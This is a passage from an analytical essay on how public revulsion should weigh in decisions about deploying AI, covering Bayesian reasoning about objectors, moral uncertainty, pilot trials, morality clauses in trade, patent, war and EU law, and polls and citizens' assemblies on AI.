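A 10% chance means odds of 1/9, so to change the district's decision the reaction must raise the odds from 1/19 to above 1/9. That takes a likelihood ratio of more than 19/9, or about 2.1. The ratio needed depends heavily on the specialists' estimate. If they had said 8%, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough, and if they had said 1%, it would take 11. Revulsion is therefore most likely to change the decision when the specialists' estimate is close to 10%.

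### What makes a reaction informative

Suppose that parents in this district also protested against electronic registers, tablets and online homework. If they are revolted by 95% of harmful systems and 90% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and the probability of harm rises only from 5% to about 5.3%. Their revulsion is weak evidence about this system because they object to almost every new system.

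False alarms also limit the ratio. If parents are revolted by half of the harmless systems, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if they are revolted by every harmful one. That is too low to change this decision. To reach 2.1, they must be revolted by fewer than half of the harmless systems. Mazur's count of health warnings left out the technologies that alarmed nobody, so it can't measure how often people stay calm about harmless ones.

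A specific complaint will often have a higher likelihood ratio than general disgust. Suppose several parents of autistic pupils say that the software will mistake a lack of eye contact for boredom. They are much more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false, because they have practised reading their children's faces for years and soon find out when they are wrong. The district shouldn't spend long guessing the ratio, though, because it can ask those families to help test the software.

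Parents' calm is also evidence. With the rates in the middle row, parents would stay calm about 20% of harmful systems and 60% of harmless ones. That ratio of one third would lower the chance of harm from 5% to 1.7%. But this only works for harms that parents would notice, which excludes a vendor quietly selling the recordings.

### Why a thousand objectors are not a thousand observations

Suppose the district receives a petition with 1,000 signatures. The ratios so far were for the reaction of parents as a group, but the district could also try to calculate the group's ratio from individual objections. If each parent's objection had a ratio of 1.2 and the parents had all judged independently, the district would raise 1.2 to the 1,000th power. The result has 80 digits and would make harm practically certain, which is absurd.

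The parents did not judge independently. People tend to rely on similar information and to process it in similar ways, and social influence makes their shared errors worse, according to the research that *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reviews. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The number of independent judgements that *n* people are worth is then

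effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 parents and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,000/200.8, or about 5.

The formula comes from what happens to errors in an average. As Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, sets out, the variance of the average error of *n* people is the variance for one person multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

As more people join, the second term, which is each person's own error, shrinks towards zero, but the first term, which is the error they share, stays the same size. The effective number can therefore never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5 here. Ten parents count as 3.6 independent ones, so the other 990 signatures add only about 1.4. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 counts as about ten independent voters.

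*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine AI models that graded the same 1,000 items. The correlation averaged 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, which would be expected to happen less than once if their errors were independent.

Nobody seems to have measured how correlated parents' objections are, and the district's decision could depend on it. Roughly, if five objections are independent and each has a ratio of 1.2, their combined ratio is about 2.5, which raises the chance of harm to 11.6% and rules the cameras out. If the correlation is 0.5, the petition counts as only two independent objections, and the chance is 7%. A full calculation would also include the parents who were asked to sign and refused, whose ratios are below 1.

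The formula assumes that every pair of people is equally correlated, which is rarely true. If 990 signatories shared one post and the other ten have children who once attended a school with these cameras, the district should listen to the ten separately. It can also reduce the correlation by asking parents individually for their views before the public meeting.

Specialists share biases too. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduce bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random errors still cancel out, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as a single member. If the 5% is the average of estimates from twelve engineers who all trained in the same laboratory, it deserves the same suspicion as the petition.

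### Counting the same evidence twice

Parents and specialists may also be reacting to the same evidence. Suppose a newspaper reported that similar cameras at a school in another city got several pupils suspended by mistake. The specialists had put the chance of harm at 2.6%, and after reading the article, which had a likelihood ratio of 2, they raised it to 5%. The parents read the same article and were revolted. If the district now doubles the odds again because of the parents' revulsion, it counts the article twice and gets 9.5%.

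*Combining Overlapping Information* deals with the same problem among experts whose opinions rest on shared information. The remedy is to ask how many times as likely the parents' reaction is if the cameras are harmful as if they are not, *given that everybody has read the article*. If an article like that would revolt parents whether or not this district's cameras were harmful, the ratio is close to 1.

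Double counting can happen more directly. The specialists may have attended the public meeting and raised their estimate because of what parents said, so the 5% already includes their complaint. Or the specialists' report may leak, and parents may be revolted because they read that there is a 5% chance of serious harm. The district can avoid both problems by getting the specialists' estimate in writing before the meeting and asking them afterwards what, if anything, they would change. If they change the estimate, the district should use the new figure without adding the parents' reaction to it.

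### When the objection is one of principle

Some parents would object even if the chance of harm were zero, because they think it wrong for a machine to monitor a child's feelings. The district can't use Bayes' rule to weigh this objection, since no later event would show whether the parents were right, but it could still respond in several ways.

One option is to treat the objection as a fixed constraint and never install such cameras, whatever the benefit. The European Union has largely done this for schools by law. The advantage is that a vendor can't overcome a constraint by offering a better product. The main difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, is that almost any action has some chance of violating a constraint. An absolute rule therefore needs a threshold for how much chance is too much, and any particular threshold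 looks arbitrary.

Thresholds also give odd results when risks add up, a problem raised by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Suppose the district forbids any camera plan with more than a 1% chance of monitoring a child without parental consent. In each of ten schools, the chance of such a mistake is 0.5%. The district may approve the schools one at a time, but it may not approve all ten in a single vote, because the combined plan has a 4.9% chance of at least one mistake. Some philosophers reply that the threshold should apply to each child rather than to the whole plan. But the risks to one child can also add up, for example across ten classrooms.

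This difficulty matters less for an outright ban on the cameras, because they are meant to read feelings and nobody has to guess whether they will. The district would still have to explain why this revulsion deserves a permanent ban when others don't.

It could put the question to a vote instead, which treats the residents as equals and produces an answer. The main objection is that the voters may not be the people affected. Pupils can't vote, and many of the adults who can vote don't have a child in the schools. A vote also gives a resident with a faint preference for modern equipment the same weight as a mother who thinks her son is being wronged.

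Some philosophers would have the district weigh each moral view by how likely it is to be correct, as it would weigh uncertain facts. They call this *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. Suppose that board members give a 30% chance to the view that the cameras are seriously wrong. On that view, installing them scores −50, and on the other view it scores +20. The expected score is

0.3 × (−50) + 0.7 × 20 = −1

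so the district should refuse. But if the wrong scores −40 instead of −50, the total is +2 and the district should go ahead. The main objection to the method is that nobody knows how to choose between −50 and −40, because one view is about pupils' welfare and the other is about what may be done to a child, and they have no common unit. The method can also let an extreme view take over. A 1% chance that the cameras are an atrocity scoring −10,000 would outweigh everything else, which rewards whoever describes the wrong in the most lurid terms.

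Even when people agree on how each moral theory scores the options, the decision depends on the rule for combining the scores. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) applied several rules to an invented decision about a COVID-19 lockdown, using three moral theories and the same scores each time. Maximising the expected score led to a full lockdown, using only each theory's ranking of the options led to a partial lockdown, and avoiding the worst possible score led to no lockdown.

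Van de Poel adds that a score doesn't justify a decision. A superintendent who tells parents that the calculation came to −1 hasn't given them a reason. Van de Poel would rather have decision-makers deliberate with reasons from several moral theories. One method, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is to imagine each possible outcome and ask whether the decision would still look acceptable afterwards. The district's board could picture itself explaining to a fifteen-year-old why it kept a three-year record of her moods. This seems more useful than the scores, although it may not resolve differences in the board members' values.

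### Distress as a cost

Other parents simply hate the idea, and the district can treat their distress as a cost of the cameras. If 1,000 parents would each give up $30 a year to be rid of the cameras, the district can weigh a cost of $30,000 a year against the benefit. Here each parent counts separately, even though their opinions may all come from one video, because each of them has to live with the result.

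But prejudice would then count too. In 1957, white crowds in Little Rock, Arkansas, were sincerely distressed that nine Black pupils were about to enter Central High School. A calculation that only adds up distress would have counted theirs as a reason to keep the pupils out. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out preferences about how other people should be treated. This would exclude the crowds' distress and keep a parent's unease about cameras pointed at her own family. But it would also exclude a childless neighbour's sympathy for the pupils, so the district would have to consider that sympathy as a moral argument instead.

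If distress is a harm, a large enough benefit should outweigh it. *Paying for Kidneys?* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) tested whether people accept such a tradeoff by asking 2,666 Americans about paying kidney donors. Such payments are illegal in the United States, where several thousand people a year die because they can't find a donor. Each participant considered one payment system and said whether they would support it at each of five levels of success, from no extra transplants to enough for everyone who needed one.

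About 21% opposed payment regardless of the number of transplants, and 46% supported it regardless. Only 18% switched from opposition to support as the number of transplants rose. Another 4.5% switched the other way, and the rest showed no clear pattern. Some opponents held their position even when it meant giving up a dollar. The researchers offered participants an extra dollar if they allowed a one-dollar donation to a group that favours expanding compensation for donors, and 21% of the firm opponents agreed, compared with 43% of everyone else.

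Support depended more on who paid the donor than on whether the donor got $30,000 or $100,000, which made little difference. When a public agency paid, 64% of participants were in favour even with no extra transplants. When the patient paid, only 63% were in favour even if the system met the whole need for transplants. Elias and colleagues estimate that having patients pay reduced support by as much as a 57-percentage-point rise in transplants would have increased it. Participants worried mainly that making patients pay would be unfair to them.

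The district might therefore do better to change the cameras than to advertise their benefits. If parents' revulsion comes from the named record of each child's moods, software that reports only how many pupils in the room look lost could remove much of the distress and be almost as useful. The kidney survey can't show how much distress *should* count, because it measures what bystanders would trade, and their refusal harms the people who die waiting for a kidney.

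### Deciding now, trying it out or waiting

Besides installing the cameras permanently or rejecting them, the district could install them for a year and then review them. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models a similar choice over two periods. The table adapts that model to the cameras, counting the gain from one year of harmless cameras as 1 and the loss from one year of harmful ones as 9. It assumes that a year of use reveals for certain whether the cameras are harmful, and that the district can then remove them without further loss.

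| Chance of serious harm | Install for two years, with no way back | Install for one year, then keep or remove | Wait a year for another district's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| 9.5% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 11.6% | −0.32 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 21% | −2.20 | −0.31 | 0.79 |

If the chance of harm is 11.6%, for example, the first year is worth 1 − 10 × 0.116 = −0.16 on average. The district keeps the cameras for a second year only if they prove harmless, which adds 0.884 on average, so the total is 0.72. A one-year trial is better than no cameras if the chance of harm is below about 18%. The parents' revulsion would therefore justify blocking the trial only if its likelihood ratio were above 4.2, twice the ratio needed to justify blocking a permanent installation.

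Waiting is even better when another district will publish its results within the year. In that case, it beats a trial whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) similarly finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually if it can learn about the risks over time. But if the only way to learn is to use the cameras, and every district waits for the others, nobody learns anything from a year's delay. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, a pilot is better than waiting when what the company learns from it is worth more than it costs.

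A pilot also has to be able to change the decision. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of full use, so a pilot in one school out of ten has a 10% chance of exposing harmful cameras. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls only from 11.6% to 10.6%, still above the 10% line, and the district has put pupils at risk for nothing. Small pilots are more informative if the harm is common enough to show up in one school. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) allows for this and finds that limited testing is valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. It recommends that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited test, then use the test results to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

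Reversing the decision involves more than taking down the cameras. If the district dismisses its counsellors to pay for them, or the vendor keeps the recordings, the second column of the table is more accurate than the third. A pupil wrongly suspended during the trial can't get the term back. A trial also doesn't answer the objection of principle, since parents who think it wrong to monitor children's feelings will still object to doing it in one school for one year.

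### What the numbers cannot supply

Nobody has the data to say whether the parents' likelihood ratio is 1.2 or 5, and a district that invents a figure can get whatever answer it wants. It is more honest for the board to calculate the ratio at which revulsion would change the decision, here 2.1, and then ask whether local parents are really about twice as likely to be revolted by harmful systems as by harmless ones. The answer is no if they have protested against every new system since the electronic register, but it may well be yes if this is their first protest in ten years.

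The "nine times" doesn't come from the calculation either. A board member who thinks serious harm would be only four times as bad as the benefit is good should accept a risk of up to 20%, and it would take a likelihood ratio of 4.75 to raise the specialists' 5% that far and change her mind. A colleague who thinks it would be thirty times as bad should reject any risk above 3.2%, so for him the specialists' 5% is already too high and the parents' reaction makes no difference.

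## Laws that already give weight to public morality

A school board can choose how much weight to give parents' revulsion, unless the law already sets that weight. Trade law, patent law, the law of war and the European Union's rules on GM crops all give moral disapproval some weight, and the EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI partly on moral grounds. These laws differ considerably in what an objector has to prove.

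### Seals and hormones

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of most seal products because many Europeans thought commercial seal hunts were cruel. Canada and Norway complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose main treaty on trade in goods, the GATT, restricts such bans. Article XX(a) of the treaty makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals". In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the ban met this description, according to *EC* (2021), the WTO's summary of the case.

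Canada argued that the EU could not object to cruelty to seals while it tolerated slaughterhouses and hunting on land, but the Appellate Body disagreed. ASIL's *Sealing the Deal*, by the law scholars Rob Howse, Joanna Langille and Katie Sykes, defends the ruling, arguing that no real legislature could treat all similar moral problems alike. Canada also wanted the EU to prove a risk to public morals, as it would have to prove a risk to health. The Appellate Body replied that methods of risk assessment are little help in finding out what a society considers wrong.

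The EU still lost part of the case. Article XX forbids governments to use its exceptions for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. The EU had exempted seals killed by Inuit and other indigenous hunters, which covered nearly all of Greenland's seal products but very few of Canada's or Norway's. It had also done nothing to make the exempted hunts less cruel, which was hard to reconcile with a ban based on cruelty. In 2015 the EU tightened the exemption and kept the ban. The United States had made a similar mistake with its ban on online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that the ban protected public morals, but objected that US law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races.

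A government that restricts food on health grounds must instead base the restriction on a risk assessment, as another WTO treaty, the SPS Agreement, requires. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which many consumers feared would cause cancer. One scientist told the WTO that perhaps one woman in a million would get breast cancer from such meat. But he had not studied hormone residues in meat himself, and in *EC–Hormones* (1998) the Appellate Body found that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment. Public anxiety helped the EU only on a side issue, as evidence that the ban was not disguised protection for European farmers. In *EC–Biotech* (2006) a WTO panel ruled against six European governments that had banned GM crops after the EU's own scientific committees had cleared them.

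### How the label changes the evidence

Suppose a government wants to ban imports of meat from cloned cattle. If it tells the WTO that the meat may be unsafe, it needs a risk assessment, and the ban can fail if scientists find nothing wrong. If it says that its citizens think cloning animals for food is wrong, it has to show that they actually hold this value. The ban is the same in both cases, so a government with weak scientific evidence has a good reason to call its objection moral.

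Howse, Langille and Sykes think the existing safeguards are enough, because the value has to be genuine and important and disguised protectionism is banned. Those safeguards should stop a government from inventing a moral concern to help its own farmers, but they are less likely to catch an honest mistake. If people think cloned meat is immoral mainly because they wrongly believe it causes cancer, calling their objection moral keeps that belief from being tested. Individual opponents of AI tend to do the reverse and defend moral objections in practical terms, so a council can't rely on how an objection is labelled in either case.

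(The SPS Agreement covers food safety, pests and diseases, so a government that banned an AI program would not face its demand for a risk assessment. The WTO's treaty on services, which decided the gambling case, has its own exception for public morals.)

### Patents on mice and plants

Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention forbids patents on inventions whose publication or exploitation would be contrary to "'ordre public' or morality". *Ordre public* covers public security, people's physical safety and the environment. The officials who prepared the convention recognised that Europe had no common definition of morality and left European institutions to work one out.

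The best-known case concerned the Oncomouse, which Harvard researchers had engineered to develop cancer easily. In 1990 a board of appeal at the European Patent Office told the examiners to weigh the animals' suffering and any risk to the environment against the invention's usefulness to humanity. The examiners then granted the patent. In 2004 another board narrowed it from all rodents to mice, because any rodent engineered this way would suffer but the evidence of medical benefit was about mice. This test works well for objections about suffering but does little to address the view that patenting any animal is wrong.

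In *Plant Genetic Systems*, Greenpeace challenged a patent on plants engineered to survive a weedkiller. The European Patent Office's opposition division upheld the patent, saying that the invention was not "so abhorrent to the vast majority of the public" that a patent would be inconceivable. *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995) shows that the appeal board considered norms rather than how people feel. It asked whether using the invention would break the accepted standards of conduct "deeply rooted" in European culture. People often call the abhorrence standard the case's test, and the office's guidelines for examiners use similar words.

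Greenpeace offered two surveys. In one, 82% of Swedish farmers were against genetic engineering, and in the other, 69% of Swiss respondents opposed patents on animals and plants. The board gave several reasons for not treating them as decisive:

- Polls don't necessarily reflect deeply rooted norms.
- Results can change quickly, and depend on the questions and the sample.
- A group such as farmers may answer according to its own interests.
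- A useful poll would have to ask about this particular invention, which the board thought hardly feasible.

The European Patent Office's *2.2.2 Assessment of an objection according to Article 53(a) EPC* reports that another board took the same view of polls in the 2004 mouse case. Most of these reasons for caution are good, but the last one matters less to a school district, which can easily ask parents about one particular camera. The board also had no better evidence of what Europeans accept. It argued by analogy instead, saying that genetic engineers have the same aim as traditional plant breeders, who also try to improve plants by giving them new genes. That would probably not persuade someone who objects to moving genes between unrelated species.

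The board treated the environmental objection separately and wanted firmer evidence for it. Greenpeace's documents described how the crops might become weeds or pass on their resistance, and the board decided that possible hazards were not enough. It also declined to weigh benefits against disadvantages, since nobody had proved any actual disadvantage. (Greenpeace did get the claims to whole plants struck out, but only because they covered plant varieties, which the convention excludes anyway.)

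The main weakness of Article 53(a) is that refusing a patent doesn't stop anyone from using the invention. It may even make the invention cheaper, since nobody has to pay for a licence. For some biotechnology, the office now also has a fixed list of four categories that are unpatentable without any further test under Article 53(a), according to xepc.eu's *CLR I B 2 Breaches of "ordre public" or morality*. One is processes for cloning human beings, a practice Kass found repugnant.

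### The dictates of public conscience

In 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague could not agree whether civilians who resist an occupying army should count as lawful fighters. As a compromise, the Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed that where the treaty had no rule, people would still be protected by principles that come from custom, humanity and the public conscience. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeats this *Martens clause* in modern wording, which refers to "the dictates of public conscience".

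Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies in cases that treaties don't cover. Others think it should guide judges when a rule is unclear. The boldest reading is that a weapon can be illegal simply because public conscience condemns it.

The leading case on the Martens Clause is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Britain argued that the clause could not make a weapon illegal by itself, so opponents of nuclear weapons had to point to a separate rule prohibiting them. Russia thought that later treaties had made the clause obsolete. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented, held that it was a binding rule in its own right. The court had no doubt that the clause still applied, and said it had worked well as military technology changed. But it did not declare nuclear weapons illegal on that basis.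 It found that using them would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake.

The bold reading of the clause is attractive because treaties take years to negotiate and a new weapon may arrive long before there is a rule for it, but this reading leaves nobody able to say in advance what is illegal. UN resolutions record what governments think, surveys usually cover a few countries, and campaigners, including those who now cite the clause against autonomous weapons, represent only their own views. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese concluded in 2000 that courts had mainly used the clause to interpret other rules. That use seems safer, given how little anyone knows about the moral views of eight billion people.

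### Crops that passed the safety assessment

EU countries argued for years about GM crops that the EU's scientists considered safe. A government that wanted to ban an authorised crop generally had to present new evidence of danger, although many of the objections weren't about danger. *Directive (EU) 2015/412* gave governments two other ways to refuse. During authorisation, a government can ask the applicant to exclude the country's territory, and the exclusion takes effect unless the applicant objects within 30 days. After authorisation, a government can ban cultivation for reasons "distinct from and complementary to" the safety assessment, such as land use, farming policy or socioeconomic effects.

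Italy's experience shows how much easier the directive made a ban. In 2013 Italy banned an insect-resistant maize, MON 810, as an emergency safety measure, though the EU's food safety agency found no new evidence of danger. A farmer, Giorgio Fidenato, planted the maize anyway, and prosecutors charged him. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such an emergency ban requires a clear and serious risk. By then Italy had used the directive to ban cultivation of the maize throughout its territory, without having to show any danger. Sixteen other countries and four regions did the same in 2015.

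Winter's *Cultivation Restrictions for Genetically Modified Plants* describes the directive as a possible model for trade law in general, because the directive allows for differences in how societies perceive and judge risks. Norway had a similar power earlier. Roger's *In the Public Interest?* reports that Norwegian authorities have considered the social case for GM organisms since 1994.

The directive gives surprisingly little weight to moral objections. Its list of reasons doesn't mention ethics, so a government would probably have to call its objection "public policy", which according to EU Monitor can't normally justify a ban on its own. A government whose citizens simply think GM crops are wrong therefore has to find a second reason, such as protecting small farms. This encourages governments to present moral objections as practical ones, whereas trade law encourages them to present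 other objections as moral. The directive also covers only cultivation, so shops in a country that bans growing GM maize can still sell products made from it.

### What the AI Act bans outright

The EU's AI Act lets companies sell "high-risk" AI systems if they manage the risks, but Article 5 bans some practices (artificialintelligenceact.eu). One is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. A city would break this ban if it used such a rating to refuse someone a flat because they had returned library books late. Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

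The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the ban on reading emotions requires no proof of harm. The school district's cameras would therefore be illegal in the EU even if they never misread a child. The ban on reading emotions rests on doubts about the science as well as on principle. According to the Act's preamble, people express emotions differently across cultures and situations.

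By contrast, the Act lists AI for sorting emergency calls and emergency patients as high-risk. The supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That process has no separate step for considering moral disapproval, so a hospital board that wants to consider it has to do so itself.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both the list and the timetable:

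| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The original Article 5 bans, including social scoring and emotion inference | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

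The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban applies from December 2026. The EU delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies need such standards to know how much testing is enough, but they can understand the ban on selling mood detectors to schools without them.

The new bans mix prohibition with risk management. A company may not sell a system designed to make these images. It may sell a general image generator that could foreseeably be made to produce them, provided it has reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by setting out to make such material.

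A fixed list is easy to apply but seems to go out of date, since the EU had to add two bans within two years of the original Act. Its boundaries can also look arbitrary. A shopping centre may read customers' emotions under the high-risk rules, but a school may not read its pupils' emotions. And since the Act doesn't count tiredness as an emotion, a vendor could try to sell the school a camera that detects tired pupils. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system outside Article 5 may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules. In 2022, before the Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority used those rules to fine a bank that had analysed emotions in customers' phone calls.

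### Where the rules agree and conflict

| Rule | Whose morality counts | What a successful objection stops |
|---|---|---|
| GATT, Article XX(a) | The importing country's | Imports and sales there |
| Patent Convention, Article 53(a) | European culture's | The patent, but not the use |
| Martens clause | Humanity's, in theory | The weapon, on the boldest reading |
| Directive 2015/412 | The national or regional government's | Cultivation, but not sale |
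| AI Act, Article 5 | EU legislators' | Sale and use in the EU |

None of these rules lets a majority in an opinion poll block something directly. A legislature or government has to adopt the objection, or a court has to find that it reflects an established norm. This protects unpopular groups from short-lived public disgust, but, like Fischer's rule of thumb, it also makes it hard for a new moral insight to be considered.

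The rules conflict over what to do when the evidence of harm is uncertain. The patent board refused to act on unproven hazards, while the EU banned emotion inference in schools partly because nobody had proved that it works. The difference may be reasonable, since other regulators would still check the crops before farmers planted them, whereas schoolchildren may have no other protection against emotion inference.

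The EU directive and WTO rules can also conflict directly. The *EC–Biotech* panel read the SPS Agreement broadly enough to cover damage from GM plants spreading into other crops. A government that bans GM maize to keep it out of neighbouring fields may therefore satisfy the EU directive but still need a risk assessment to defend the ban at the WTO.

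## Polls, citizens' assemblies and votes on AI deployment

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to assess the risks. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither EU nor German law requires them to consult the people affected. A public body that wants to know what those people think has to choose its own method.

Suppose a city's housing court is considering a program that reads both sides' papers in a rent dispute and proposes a settlement without involving a judge. The city could seek the public's judgement in several ways.

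| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | How the answers combine | Who decides afterwards | Objection it handles best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A random sample | Usually nothing | Percentages | Officials | Preference |
| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Briefings, discussion, experts' answers | Private surveys before and after | Officials | Harm |
| Citizens' assembly | Volunteers drawn by lot to resemble the population | Several days of hearings | Debate, votes, written proposals | Officials | Principle |
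| Company consultation | People the company or its partners recruit | Varies | Varies | The company | Preference |
| Ballot | Whoever votes | Whatever the campaigns tell them | Majority rule | The voters, if the result is binding | Principle, once argument has run out |

### Opinion polls

A poll can cheaply measure how many people share a preference objection, but the wording of the question affects the answer. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Each pollster worded the question differently, and the share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

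One remedy is to have people who disagree write the questions together. The director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) and Dean Ball, a sceptic of AI regulation, wrote the questions for a poll on a Californian AI safety bill. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by 2.5 to 1, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. A pollster can also include arguments for and against each option, as CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) did for 79 economic policies. CSAIP doesn't simply endorse the winners, because the most popular policies may not be the best ones.

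Kieslich and colleagues gave 488 Germans a scenario much like the housing court's plan, in which a tenant and a landlord each take legal advice from AI and another AI system then settles the case without a judge. Respondents wrote down the risks and benefits, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The average was 3.29 for legal advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly above the midpoint. The AI Act puts the two uses in different risk classes, but the public apparently saw little difference between them.

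When asked about using AI to settle disputes, respondents worried most often about mistakes, and then about the lack of a human element. The city can reduce mistakes by buying a better program, but no program can supply the human element. Some of the most useful concerns, such as the worry that people will sue more often once AI drafts their complaints, came up in fewer than 5% of the answers about legal advice. They still belong on the city's list of harms to check.

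Kieslich and colleagues think broad agreement on legal AI is unlikely for now, so they would offer it alongside existing services. That would satisfy a tenant who simply dislikes the program, as long as asking for a judge doesn't add six months to the wait.

### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, now at Stanford, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Participants answer a survey, read a balanced briefing, discuss it in small groups, question a panel of experts and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys but does nothing in between, which lets the organisers subtract any change that would have happened anyway:

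effect of deliberating = change among participants − change in the control group

Suppose support for the housing program rises from 30% to 45% among participants. If it also rises from 30% to 34% in the control group, perhaps because of a news story, deliberation added 11 points.

For Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado met in October 2025 to consider a Colorado law on AI that helps to make decisions about people, for example in hiring, health care and housing. The national control group had 273 people and the Colorado one had 67. A percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado group could give only a rough picture of opinion in the state. The law's future depended on other people. The governor had convened advocates for business, education and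 consumers, who agreed on a plan to replace it, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

Deliberation has often made people more favourable to AI. CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, summarises an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues on AI in government. Participants discussed its use in placing refugees, granting parole and moving people from welfare into work, and became more supportive as they learned about the cases. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the views of AI users and non-users moved closer together when 1,545 people in four countries discussed chatbots.

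Learning more about AI can make people object to it more, so a vendor shouldn't assume that people object only because they don't understand it. In Bara's experiment, people who read how image generators work judged AI art less acceptable. The effect also depends on what people learn. A briefing about shorter queues at the housing court will probably increase support for AI, and a briefing about families who lost their homes through a software error will probably reduce it, even if both are accurate. The city should let critics of the program help write the briefing.

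Deliberative polls suit objections based on harm because participants can find out whether their fears are justified and what would reduce the danger. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. They were wary of agents in medicine and finance, but more open to them if, for example, the user had to approve each final action (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*). Such safeguards would not have persuaded people who think a machine should never do this work.

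### Citizens' assemblies

The Swiss technical university EPFL organised a citizens' assembly on AI with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers drew the assembly's 40 members from them by a lottery that gave better odds to under-represented groups.

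About 3% of the people invited volunteered. Some 49% of these volunteers had a university-level education, against 44% of all respondents, and only 7% placed themselves on the political right, against 11%. The lottery more than corrected the difference in education (37.5% in the final group) and partly corrected the one in politics (8%). But the organisers didn't balance the group by opinion of AI, so if people with strong feelings about AI were more likely to volunteer, the lottery would not have removed that bias.

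Over two weekends the members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues and wrote four proposals on each. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for works made by humans. The 39 members who completed a questionnaire viewed AI more favourably on average by the end. An official who saw only that improvement would have missed that the members also opposed letting AI make decisions in their place and wanted everyone to be free not to use it.

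An assembly is well suited to objections of principle because members have time to give reasons and answer each other, whereas a tick-box poll records only that someone is opposed. A housing assembly could ask a tenant why a person rather than an AI must decide her case, and whether she would be satisfied if a judge read every settlement before it took effect. She might reply that a judge who has to approve 80 settlements in a morning isn't deciding any of them.

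The Swiss proposals are too general to answer a question like that. An audit body could approve or reject the housing program, but the assembly didn't decide which standard the body should apply. The organisers offer the proposals as a basis for further discussion, so nobody has to adopt them. A city that wants help with a particular decision should ask its assembly about that decision and promise to explain publicly why it rejects any recommendation.

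### When participants choose themselves

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate on GM crops called *GM Nation?*. Anyone could come to the meetings or fill in a questionnaire, and about 37,000 people returned one. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. When independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample of the public that summer, only a little over a third opposed GM food, and about as many neither supported nor opposed it.

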